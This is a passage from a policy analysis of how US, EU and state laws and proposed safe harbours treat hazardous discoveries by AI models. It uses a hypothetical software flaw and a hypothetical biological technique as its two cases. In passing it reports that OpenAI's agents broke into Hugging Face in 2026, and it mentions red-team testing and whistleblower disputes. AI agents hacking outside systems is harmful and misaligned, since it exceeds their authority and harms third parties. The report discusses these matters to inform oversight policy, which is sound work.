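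The EU rule reaches further once somebody has attacked. It has no minimum of 50 victims, and it includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly. If criminals used a developer's model to exploit Find A and shut down a hospital, the developer would probably have to report it. By then the report would be too late to serve as a warning. It would also go to officials who can't patch the library, and none of the three laws tells the developer to contact the maintainers. (The Cyber Resilience Act does require some manufacturers to do that, but only for components of their own products.)

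Find B fits the state definitions better, because they include expert-level help with a biological weapon whether or not a human is directing the model. The discovery is evidence that the model could give such help, so a large developer that assessed this risk would have to send California a summary of its assessment. But the summary could describe the model's general skill in biology and leave out Find B. The duty applies to "any assessment", so a developer that hadn't done one would have nothing to send, though it could be fined for ignoring its own published safety framework.

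The EU code comes closest to covering Find B. Signatories must examine whether a model could help people make biological weapons, and must update their report to the AI Office if they learn something that undermines their earlier judgment that the model's risks were acceptable. Discovering Find B might well require such an update, but the update would be about the model, and the developer might not have to explain the technique.

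The state laws also give developers an odd incentive to publish. Their definition of catastrophic risk excludes the risk from information that people can already get, in much the same form, from a source other than an AI model. A journal article looks like such a source, so if the developer published Find B, it could argue that its chatbot no longer created a catastrophic risk by repeating the technique. A regulator might reply that the information in the article originally came from a model, but the laws' wording does not clearly support that reply.

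Another rule gives developers a reason to stay silent. Both states ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. A developer that knew about Find B would risk a fine if it announced that its models could not help with biological weapons, and would face less risk if it made no announcement.

California's lawmakers chose this narrow scope. A California State Assembly analysis lists amendments that merged the separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into that of "catastrophic risk" and limited some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". A reporting duty based on dangerous capabilities would have come closer to covering Find B.

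SB 53 turned out to be too narrow even for incidents. It did not cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, told Pho that this was a mistake. OpenAI had opposed the law before asking the state to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company wants the law to "be amended to expand safeguards", as quoted in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). A wider definition of an incident would still leave out a discovery that had harmed nobody. The state has other ways to get information, such as the subpoena its attorney general has issued to OpenAI, according to *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its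 AI models* (CBS News, 2026).

Even if these laws covered Find A, the state fines might be too small to deter silence. In the first set of figures for Find A, silence was worth $0.5 million more to the developer than telling the maintainers. A $1 million fine would outweigh that only if the developer saw more than a 50% chance of having to pay it, and hardly anyone can detect silence. New York's $3 million fine for repeat violations would outweigh it at a chance above 17%. For a company with $20 billion in turnover, the EU maximum is $600 million, so a one-in-a-thousand chance would be enough.

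New York has the easiest way to close the gap. Its law lets the new office consider extra reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, so officials could try to require reports of hazardous discoveries without new legislation. A developer could argue in court that the law's definitions cover incidents and models, not discoveries.

### Whether federal law overrides the states

By early December 2026, Congress had not passed a law overriding these state rules. A year earlier, President Trump had ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't cancel a state statute by itself. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, November 2026) treats SB 53 as a law in force that California is still deciding how to implement. More states are passing similar laws, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) counts Illinois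 as the third.

Two federal proposals could change this. The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would set national standards for incident reports, independent audits, and assessments of catastrophic risk, and its sponsors want it to prevent a patchwork of state rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). Lori Trahan, a backer of the bill, released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, but the full text was not yet out, Targeted News Service reported. Senate negotiators have drafted a separate bill that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, September 2026).

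Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects that this could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state rules. If a federal law replaced those rules but kept their definition of an incident, it would make little difference to Find A or Find B.

### What a listed company must tell investors

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, so it now also has duties to investors. American law requires a listed company to file regular reports, which include its main risks, and to report certain events within four business days. A discovery is not one of those events, and the law doesn't require a company to announce every important fact immediately. Stock exchange rules do call for prompt disclosure of important news, but investors generally can't sue a company for breaking them.

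A fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The Supreme Court said in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that courts should judge whether an uncertain event is material by weighing its probability against its size. By that test, Find A is almost certainly immaterial to a company worth billions. Find B might be material if it could lead to a valuable drug or a ruinous lawsuit. A likely government ban on the company's best model would be material much more often than the discovery that prompted it.

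In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors can't sue under the main federal securities fraud rule when a company simply stays silent about a material fact, though they can sue over a half-truth. A company that tells investors "our models might one day find weaknesses in encryption" when it knows they already have could be liable. This gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague statements or silence, and to make sure that anything the company does say is complete enough not to mislead. The rules for share sales are stricter, because a company can be liable for leaving a required material fact out of its prospectus.

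The four-day rule covers material cybersecurity incidents only on the company's own systems. The US attorney general can delay the announcement for national security or public safety. A rule against tipping off favoured investors doesn't stop the company from privately warning officials or software maintainers. So investor law seldom forces a developer to reveal a hazardous discovery, and never requires it to publish the technical details.

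The EU's rule for companies listed there is closer to a general duty to disclose. They must publish inside information as soon as possible, but can delay if they have a legitimate reason, the delay doesn't mislead the public, and they can keep the information secret.

### Employees as a second route

An employee may disagree with a developer's decision not to disclose a dangerous discovery. AI companies normally make employees sign confidentiality agreements, and much of their pay is in shares they receive over several years. Under OpenAI's exit agreements until 2024, departing staff could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. OpenAI dropped those terms after the press reported them.

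Whistleblower laws limit how far agreements can stop employees from speaking, but they protect only particular reports to particular people. Senators and representatives of both parties introduced the federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025, but it is still a bill.

| Rule | What the report must concern | Protected recipients | Public disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | A suspected violation of law | Officials or a lawyer, in confidence; a court, under seal | Not covered |
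| California's general law | A reasonably suspected violation of law | Government, supervisors, colleagues who can investigate | Not covered |
| SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53 | State attorney general, federal authorities, supervisors, certain colleagues | Not covered |
| New York's general law | A violation of law, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety | Supervisors and public bodies | Not covered |
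| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | A violation of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal AI technology, or a failure to respond to a serious danger from AI | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, supervisors | Not covered |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | A breach of certain EU laws, including the AI Act | Internal channels and authorities | Covered in some cases |

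The best-known protection is in the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which makes employees immune from federal and state trade secret claims if they reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements or lose the right to some damages and legal fees. The immunity does not stop a company from firing the employee, and its wording leaves some room for a breach of contract claim.

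This immunity is little help to someone who wants to disclose a hazardous discovery, because keeping such a discovery secret is usually legal. An engineer who tells a federal official about Find A has no violation to report. Emailing the library's maintainers would do far more good, since only they can fix the flaw, but the law does not protect the engineer for doing so because the maintainers are neither officials nor lawyers.

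SB 53 drops the requirement of a violation, which is an improvement. An employee who wins a lawsuit under it can recover legal fees. Once an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the report. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give monthly updates to the person who used it, and share reports with directors every quarter.

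However, SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That leaves out most of the cryptographers and biologists who would be first to understand a discovery. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) describes critics' complaint that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. Find A also does not qualify as a catastrophic risk, so a report about it would be unprotected even if it came from a covered employee.

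MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final RAISE Act left out whistleblower protection. The omission matters less because New York's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job and includes dangers that break no law. But the danger must come from something the employer does. Storing Find B carelessly would probably qualify, but it is less clear that staying silent about a flaw in somebody else's software would.

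The proposed federal act would protect contractors as well as employees, and those who won their claims could get their jobs back with double back pay. Its phrase about failing to respond to a danger fits a hazardous discovery better than any other wording in these American texts. An employee who thought a developer had waited too long to act on Find B could tell a member of Congress. For Find A, the employee would have to argue that the danger comes from AI and not just from old code, for instance because customers could use the same model to find the flaw.

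European law is the only law in the table that sometimes protects whistleblowers who go to the press. It does so if the authorities fail to act in time, or if the whistleblower has good reason to fear an imminent or obvious danger to the public. But the report must still concern a breach of EU law, and a dangerous discovery may not involve one.

An employee may overrate a danger or fail to see that publishing the details would make it worse, and the unilateralist's curse applies to a company's staff at least as much as to rival companies. These are good reasons not to protect public disclosure of hazards more widely, but they don't justify denying protection to employees who report hazards to software maintainers or qualified outside evaluators.

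### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety staff who had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026) reports the company's first explanation that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". OpenAI did not identify the information or the organisation.

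The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, then published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides. Korbak was told that the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the evaluator OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies to ensure that AI systems can still be monitored, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

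OpenAI responded on 9 October that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It said its investigation had found violations of clear policies, which it called a "significant breach of trust", as quoted in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026). OpenAI has not published the evidence.

Outsiders can't tell which account is right, and both could be partly true, because an employee can break a real rule while trying to make the company safer. Neither side has said the material included a hazardous discovery, so the case is not an example of a developer punishing someone for revealing one.

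The case shows how little the law protects employees who contact an outside evaluator. METR is not a government body, and none of the American rules in the table lists evaluators among the people an employee can safely tell. The three might have a stronger claim under SB 53 if they had warned managers about a catastrophic danger and OpenAI had fired them for that, but ABC News reports no such claim.

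Trade secret law requires reasonable secrecy measures, so a company has a reason to punish careless sharing, even with an evaluator it invited. OpenAI has not given this as its reason.

Whoever is right, the dismissals may make other employees more cautious. Suppose an engineer would lose $2 million in pay and shares if fired, and used to think that sharing a worrying result with an evaluator carried a 10% chance of dismissal. The expected cost of sharing was $200,000. If the dismissals raise the engineer's estimate to 30%, the expected cost rises to $600,000. A law that gave fired employees a 50% chance of recovering everything would reduce it to $300,000, still more than before the dismissals. The researchers said they feared such an effect and wrote that communications about their dismissal had chilled open disagreement at OpenAI. So far their account is the only evidence, and nobody has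 published a count of employees who raised concerns before and after October.

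## Proposed disclosure schemes and safe harbours

Several proposals would get dangerous information to defenders earlier than existing laws do, by requiring people to report it or by protecting those who do. Most were designed for other problems, such as flaws in AI products, so they would only partly help a developer holding Find A or Find B.

### The parts of a scheme

A disclosure scheme has to settle seven things.

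1. Who gets protection: the developer, its staff, outside testers or all of them.
2. Which claims the protection blocks. A report can lead to a fine from a regulator, a lawsuit by a vendor whose product it criticises, or a competition inquiry if rivals share information. A victim's lawyer may also use it as evidence.
3. What the report must contain: the finding alone, or also the method that led to it.
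4. Who receives it. This could be a regulator, an intelligence agency, a neutral office or the people who can fix the hazard.
5. How quickly the report is due, and whether the clock starts at the discovery or when somebody confirms it.
6. Who may use the information, and for what.
7. What forfeits the protection, usually lateness, dishonesty or recklessness.

Protection from lawsuits may affect a developer's choice less than protection for its secrets. In the first set of figures for Find A, complete immunity would make a private notice to the maintainers worth only as much to the developer as silence. Leaving the search method out of the notice made it worth more than silence, even without immunity.

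### A government coordinator for dangerous capabilities

In June 2024, AI policy researchers who had interviewed 66 experts proposed a system for the coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. They borrowed the idea from software security, but reports under the system would describe what a model can do, such as break into the computers that run a power grid. Each report would go through four steps.

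1. A finder discovers the capability. The finder can be the developer, an evaluator it hired, an independent researcher or a government tester.
2. The finder sends a standard form to a coordinator, preferably a government office. The form covers the model, the tests and their results, the planned safeguards and the computing power used. It leaves out the model's architecture, training data and training techniques, which a thief could use to build a competing system.
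3. The coordinator judges how urgent the report is and passes it to a working group for that kind of danger. The cybersecurity agency CISA would lead on cyberattacks and the health department on biological weapons.
4. The working group checks the capability and prepares defences before the public hears of it. Its members can include companies, such as those that make DNA to order. If hundreds of people could die, the coordinator also alerts the president and the National Security Council.

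The researchers wanted Congress to require developers of the most powerful models to submit reports, with penalties for missing or inaccurate ones. They set no deadline but cited a 2022 law that gives operators of critical infrastructure 72 hours to report a cyber incident.

In return, the coordinator would have to ensure that a company didn't risk regulatory penalties, leaked trade secrets or a damaged reputation by reporting. Trade secrets in the reports would be exempt from freedom of information requests. Officials would not collect information about how a developer had achieved a capability, or pass it to other companies. Employees who reported a capability on their own would be protected from retaliation.

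Checking whether a model has a dangerous capability can itself be a crime. A chemist who makes a banned drug to test a model's recipe can still be prosecuted for making it, and someone who gets a model to work out nuclear secrets may break the laws on those secrets. A developer might reasonably decide not to check. Immunity from civil lawsuits would not remove this risk, so a scheme for the worst hazards also needs either some protection from prosecution or a government laboratory that can do the test lawfully.

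In one of their fictional examples, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can attack critical infrastructure. CISA confirms the result, and government agencies use the model to find flaws and get them patched. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model and does little damage with it. Patching is the slow step. Anthropic knew of patches for only about one in eight of the flaws it had reported, so a year's warning might protect much less than the example suggests.

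The proposed office would have 15 staff and a budget of about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. That budget is plausible for reports on capabilities from the five to ten leading companies, but it would not be enough if every software flaw counted as a report, since Anthropic alone had reported more than 5,000 flaws to maintainers. The coordinator would benefit from knowing that a model is good at finding flaws in libraries like the one in Find A, but it could not handle each flaw.

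Congress never created the coordinator. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required some reports of this kind, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. In 2026 the developers took their cryptographic discoveries to the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the AI Safety Institute, one of the offices the researchers had suggested as coordinator. The two agencies were therefore already doing part of the coordinator's job, but without the proposal's guarantees about what they could do with the information.

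### Safe harbours for outside testers

Outside researchers who test AI models may break the companies' terms of service, which often ban attempts to make a model misbehave. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was testing its image generator for plagiarism. Much of this evidence comes from the researchers and their colleagues. It leaves out anyone too worried to start testing, so it could understate the problem.

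"A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming" (2024) proposes that AI companies make two promises. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would not sue researchers who tested its systems in good faith. It would treat their access as authorised and waive any conflicting terms of service. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend the researchers' accounts, or would at least offer a fair appeal. Universities or other independent bodies could decide who counts as a researcher. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, avoid harming users or taking their data, and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days.

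Under the proposal, a company would not be the only judge of whether a researcher had acted in good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved for themselves at the time. Researchers who broke the rules would lose the protection, and a court could decide afterwards whether they had broken them. A company's promises would not prevent a criminal prosecution or a lawsuit by someone else. OpenAI extended its existing safe harbour to some safety research after seeing a draft of the proposal, so companies will sometimes agree to such terms. Nobody has shown how much extra research resulted.

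The 90-day period suits a flaw in a model's safeguards, which the developer can repair, but it doesn't suit Find B. If a tester gets a released model to explain the technique, the developer can train the model to refuse, but the technique remains dangerous and the tester may be free to publish it after 90 days. A safe harbour for testers should therefore have a separate rule for information that stays dangerous after the developer has fixed the model.

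Longpre and others followed this proposal in 2025 with *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, which combined safe harbours with standard flaw reports and a shared system for sending them to every affected company. In *FLARE-AI* (2026), Longpre, Zhu and colleagues built a reporting tool of this kind after examining 12 existing systems and consulting 49 experts. The existing forms had between 7 and 53 fields. Only three systems accepted anonymous reports, and eight shared reports with other organisations. A researcher whose attack worked on several companies' models had to report it to each company separately.

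FLARE-AI has six compulsory fields and can send one report to several developers, coordinators and databases. People can also download a finished report without the tool storing a copy, which is useful for anything too sensitive for a shared database. But the tool is for problems with AI systems. It would accept a report that a chatbot explains Find B, but Find A falls outside its scope because it is a flaw in ordinary software that an AI discovered.

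Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want independent auditors to inspect the leading developers regularly, with access to confidential material. They recommend safe harbours for auditors and safety researchers who act in good faith and follow best practice, but these should avoid a "liability gap" in which protecting the auditor leaves nobody responsible for harm. Company boards and, in some cases, regulators would see the full audit report, and the public would get a summary.

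Audits might uncover discoveries that a developer had not reported, but for now they are more likely to catch a developer that forgot to report a discovery than one that is hiding it. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and only at the highest could auditors rule out serious deception by the developer. They don't think the top two levels are feasible yet.

### Liability relief in return for transparency

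The *RISE Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Senator Cynthia Lummis, would protect AI developers from lawsuits if they publish more about their models. It covers errors that an AI product makes while a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, is using it for a client. To qualify, the developer must publish a model card and the model specification before releasing the product. The model card describes how the developer trained and tested the model and what the model's limits are, and the specification contains the instructions that shape the model's behaviour. The developer must also tell professionals how the product is known to fail.

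The immunity does not cover recklessness, wilful misconduct or fraud. A developer that discovers a serious new kind of failure has 30 days to update the documents. If it misses that deadline, it loses immunity for later harm that the delay causes. *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*, from Senator Lummis's office, presents this as a fair trade and not "blanket immunity", because professionals would get better information and remain responsible for their advice.

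The bill would not cover a hazardous discovery. It defines an error as an output that is false, misleading or incomplete, or as a failure to do what the product is supposed to do. Find B is correct, and its victims would not be a professional's clients.

The bill could even lead a developer to publish dangerous information. Developers may redact the model specification only to protect trade secrets "unrelated to the safety" of the product. Suppose a developer trains its model not to reveal Find B, and its grading instructions describe the technique so that the people who grade the model's answers can recognise it. Those instructions are part of the specification, and the bill has no exception for dangerous information. The developer would have to publish them, make them too vague to be much use, or give up the immunity. California's SB 53 avoids this problem by allowing redactions for public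 safety, and the bill could do the same.

PolicySoup's *S. 2081 (119th) Bill Overview* still listed the bill as in committee in June 2026, six months after it was supposed to take effect. The bill will expire in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Texas has already enacted a narrower safe harbour. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, gives a company a defence if it discovers its own violation by testing, including deliberate attempts to make its system misbehave. The defence rewards companies for looking for problems, which negligence law often fails to do. But the Act mainly bans a few intentional abuses, such as encouraging people to harm themselves, so a developer that hides Find A does not violate it and does not need the defence.

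*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in AI companies, limits on how fast AI can improve itself, and a slower pace of development overall. The five do not include a duty to report discoveries or protection from lawsuits. An embedded evaluator with an employee's access might still learn of Find B before managers had decided what to do about it, and legislation would then have to specify whom the evaluator could tell. A slower pace would also give defenders more time before customers and rivals got models that could make the same discovery.

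Amodei published the essay on 30 November. In *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, Stanton (2026) expects AI legislation to have a better chance in the new Congress, though the White House may resist it.

| Proposal | Who gains protection | Who learns of the danger | Find A | Find B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government coordinator | Developers, testers and whistleblowers | The coordinator and the defenders it chooses | Only as evidence of what the model can do | Mostly covered, as evidence of what the model can do |
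| Safe harbours for testers | Outside testers | The developer | Not covered | Only if a tester gets it from a released model |
| FLARE-AI | Nobody; it is a reporting tool | Whoever the reporter selects | Not covered | Only the model's willingness to explain it |
| Frontier auditing | Auditors and safety researchers | Auditors, company boards and sometimes regulators | If an auditor comes across it | If an auditor comes across it |
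| RISE Act | Developers | The public, through documents about the model | Not covered | Not covered |
| Amodei's outline | Nobody named in the five elements | Embedded evaluators and auditors | If an evaluator comes across it | If an evaluator comes across it |

Only the coordinator proposal would protect developers who report something dangerous they found themselves. The proposal would have to include findings as well as capabilities to cover hazardous discoveries properly.

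### Evidence from older reporting systems

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which had no power over them, took over collecting the reports.

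NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. A pilot who broke a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension, although the FAA can still record the violation. The system does not cover crimes or accidents. It has received about two million reports, which is good evidence that people will report their mistakes to an agency that can't punish them. The number of crashes it has prevented is harder to estimate, because flying became safer for many other reasons over the same period.

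AI developers could easily copy the separation between the recipient and the regulator. Anonymity would be harder to copy, because thousands of pilots might have flown a given route, but only a few companies have a model that could find a new attack on a cipher. NASA also publishes its anonymised reports so that every airline can learn from them, which would be a mistake for Find B.

Since 1996, the US Environmental Protection Agency has reduced fines for companies that find and disclose their own violations. A company that discovers a violation through a systematic audit, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, usually within 60 days, can avoid the punitive part of the fine. The agency can still take away any profit the company made by breaking the rules. Violations that caused serious harm don't qualify.

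Jodi Short and Michael Toffel found in 2008 that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if regulators had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action, or if they were given immunity for the disclosed violations. In 2011 they found that facilities that disclosed violations and promised to police themselves went on to comply better. But in a 2004 study of the agency's records, Alexander Pfaff and Chris Sanchirico found that the typical disclosed violation was minor. Companies apparently used the policy more to disclose missing paperwork than serious pollution.

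A similar scheme for AI might therefore receive many reports of small flaws and few of discoveries like Find B. It would probably work better with inspections, because a company has more reason to report a problem that an inspector might find. At present nobody inspects AI developers for undisclosed discoveries.

The 2024 researchers wanted Congress to model their scheme on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which comes closest to covering Find A. The Act protects companies from lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, including flaws in somebody else's software, with the government or each other for security purposes. Sharing the information with the government does not forfeit trade secret protection, and regulators can't use it to punish the company's lawful activities. A developer that told the maintainers about Find A could probably rely on the Act if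 it followed the rules, such as removing irrelevant personal data. But the Act does not require companies to share, and it does not apply to biological techniques.

The evidence on how well the Act has worked is mixed. The Department of Homeland Security's inspector general reported in 2024 that the amount of information shared through the government's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, largely because one federal agency stopped contributing. That figure excludes information companies shared directly with each other, which the Act also protects but nobody counts.

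The Act's protections are also temporary. Congress has let the law lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). A stopgap funding bill in September extended it to 11 December 2026 (DiMolfetta, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*, 2026). Business groups want to use the annual defence bill to renew it for ten years (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). They include banks and utilities (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long-term renewal include a provision on free speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

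If the Act expires, information that companies have already shared stays protected, but they can't count on protection for anything they share afterwards. In early December, a lawyer could not tell a developer whether a report planned for the following week would be covered. Because the safe harbour keeps expiring, it gives companies little reason to change their habits.

### Objections and possible replies

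The most common objection to a safe harbour is that it can excuse carelessness. Suppose a developer holds a working attack that thieves have a 10% chance of stealing. A theft would cause $50 million of harm, and for $2 million the developer could cut the chance to 1%. If victims can recover all their losses, the developer expects to pay $5 million without the extra security and $2.5 million with it, so it buys the security. If reporting the attack to the government makes the developer immune from all claims, the developer saves $2 million by leaving the attack poorly guarded.

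A scheme can avoid this by protecting the report but not the underlying conduct. Victims could still sue over the careless storage, but they couldn't use the report as evidence. A 2005 federal law already does this for American hospitals. Their confidential reports to patient safety organisations are generally privileged, but the patient's medical records are not, so an injured patient can still prove what happened. Similarly, an AI developer's logs and test results would remain available to the court. However, a developer worried that its logs could be used against it would still have some reason not to look for hazards.

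A central store of information about hazards might also attract thieves and spies. In January 2024 hackers broke into a system at CISA, one of the offices the 2024 researchers suggested as coordinator. The system held security information about chemical plants, though CISA found no evidence that the hackers had taken data.

Reporting a dangerous discovery to a coordinator also creates another copy that could be stolen. Suppose ten developers each hold 20 hazardous discoveries, and each has a 2% chance a year of a breach in which all 20 are stolen. The expected loss is four discoveries a year. If a coordinator with the same chance of a breach keeps copies of all 200, the expected loss doubles to eight, and a single theft could expose all 200. The coordinator can avoid most of this added risk by keeping only a short entry for each discovery and sending experts to read the details at the developer's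 office, though in an emergency this would be slower than having the details on file.

Agencies may also exploit what they learn. Since September 2021, China has required vendors to report security flaws in their products to its industry ministry within 48 hours. Based on the timing, Microsoft suggested in 2022 that this rule had probably contributed to Chinese state hackers' growing use of previously unknown flaws. The US government has a process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying, and the NSA runs its secretariat.

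A law could limit the use of reports to defence, make a civilian agency the recipient, and require a record of everyone who sees the details, but outsiders would find it hard to detect a secret violation. For a fixable hazard, a better safeguard is for the developer to tell the maintainers at the same time as the government, so that a patch is on its way whatever the agency wants. For Find B, there is nobody to send that second report to, although the ban on biological weapons leaves an agency with fewer lawful uses for the technique.

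Victims may lose compensation if a scheme blocks their claims. Protecting only the act of reporting mostly avoids this, since few victims are harmed by the report itself. If lawmakers wanted to give developers wider immunity, they could create a fund for victims, as the United States has done for common vaccines since 1988. That fund is financed by a tax on each dose of 75 cents per disease it protects against, and injured people don't have to prove that the manufacturer was at fault. Vaccine injuries are frequent enough for officials to estimate the cost, but there is no comparable record of harm from hazardous discoveries. A pandemic would also exhaust any fund that developers could afford.

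### One design applied to Find A and Find B

The following design combines the more persuasive parts of these schemes. Its rules are illustrative, and no legislature has proposed them as a package.

| Part | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Who gets protection | The developer, its employees and contractors, and outside evaluators |
| Claims blocked | Claims over the act of reporting; nobody can use the report as evidence against the people who made it, except to prove that it was false |
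| Contents | The finding, the evidence for it and the harm it could cause, but not the search method |
| Recipient | The people who can fix the hazard, with a short notice to a civilian coordinator; if nobody can fix it, the coordinator alone |
| Deadline | 72 hours after a qualified person confirms a serious hazard |
| Permitted use | Defence only, with a record of everyone who sees the details |
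| Forfeiture | Late or false reports, reckless storage, or selling or exploiting the hazard |

The law would also fine developers for hiding a serious hazard. It would need to define "serious" clearly, because a vague definition would lead companies worried about fines to report everything.

Suppose an AI agent discovers Find A, a flaw in a software library, on a Monday and an engineer confirms it on Wednesday. By Saturday the library's maintainers must have a description of the flaw and a file that demonstrates it, ideally with a draft patch. The coordinator gets only the library's name, the flaw's severity and a hash of the report, but it can still help without the details. If the maintainers have 300 reports waiting, the coordinator can help them decide which to handle first and pay an engineer to work with them. When the patch is nearly ready, it can warn hospitals to prepare for an urgent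 update.

Under current law the developer faces almost no damages, so staying silent about Find A is worth $4 million to it. Reporting the flaw without the search method is also worth $4 million, with $2 million from publicity and $2 million from the secrets it keeps. Even a small expected fine for silence would therefore make reporting the better choice. But most flaws bring no publicity, and for those the expected fine would have to exceed $2 million. With a 5% chance of detection, the fine itself would have to exceed $40 million, far above the state maximums for missed incident reports. If auditors and protected employees raised the chance to 20%, a fine of just over $10 million would be enough.

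For Find B, the developer would tell the coordinator what kind of technique it was and how well tests had confirmed it. Two vetted biologists would then read the details at the developer's office. If they agreed that the technique was dangerous, the coordinator would bring in the health department and any laboratories that could work on a defence. It would also help to get export licences for laboratories abroad. The coordinator would review the arrangement every six months, and again before the developer released the model that had found the technique.

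A coordinator could also notice when two developers had reported the same technique, which nobody else could do while both kept it secret. Duplicate reports would be a sign that the technique was unlikely to stay secret much longer, and over time they would give a better estimate of the rediscovery rate. Staff would have to compare the text of the reports rather than their hashes, because two descriptions of the same technique produce different hashes.

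The design could not stop the developer from announcing Find B after reporting it, because a legal ban would be a prior restraint. In the earlier figures, an announcement was worth $2.5 million more to the developer than managed access. Paying the developer slightly more than that to choose managed access would remove its financial reason to announce and avoid $27.5 million of expected harm, but it would also reward companies for finding more techniques like Find B.

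Scientific credit is a safer reward than cash. Some companies would still search for dangerous techniques to earn it, but probably fewer than would for money. The coordinator could certify the date of the discovery and help the developer publish an outline once defences were more advanced. A company that wanted publicity before an imminent share sale would not be willing to wait that long.
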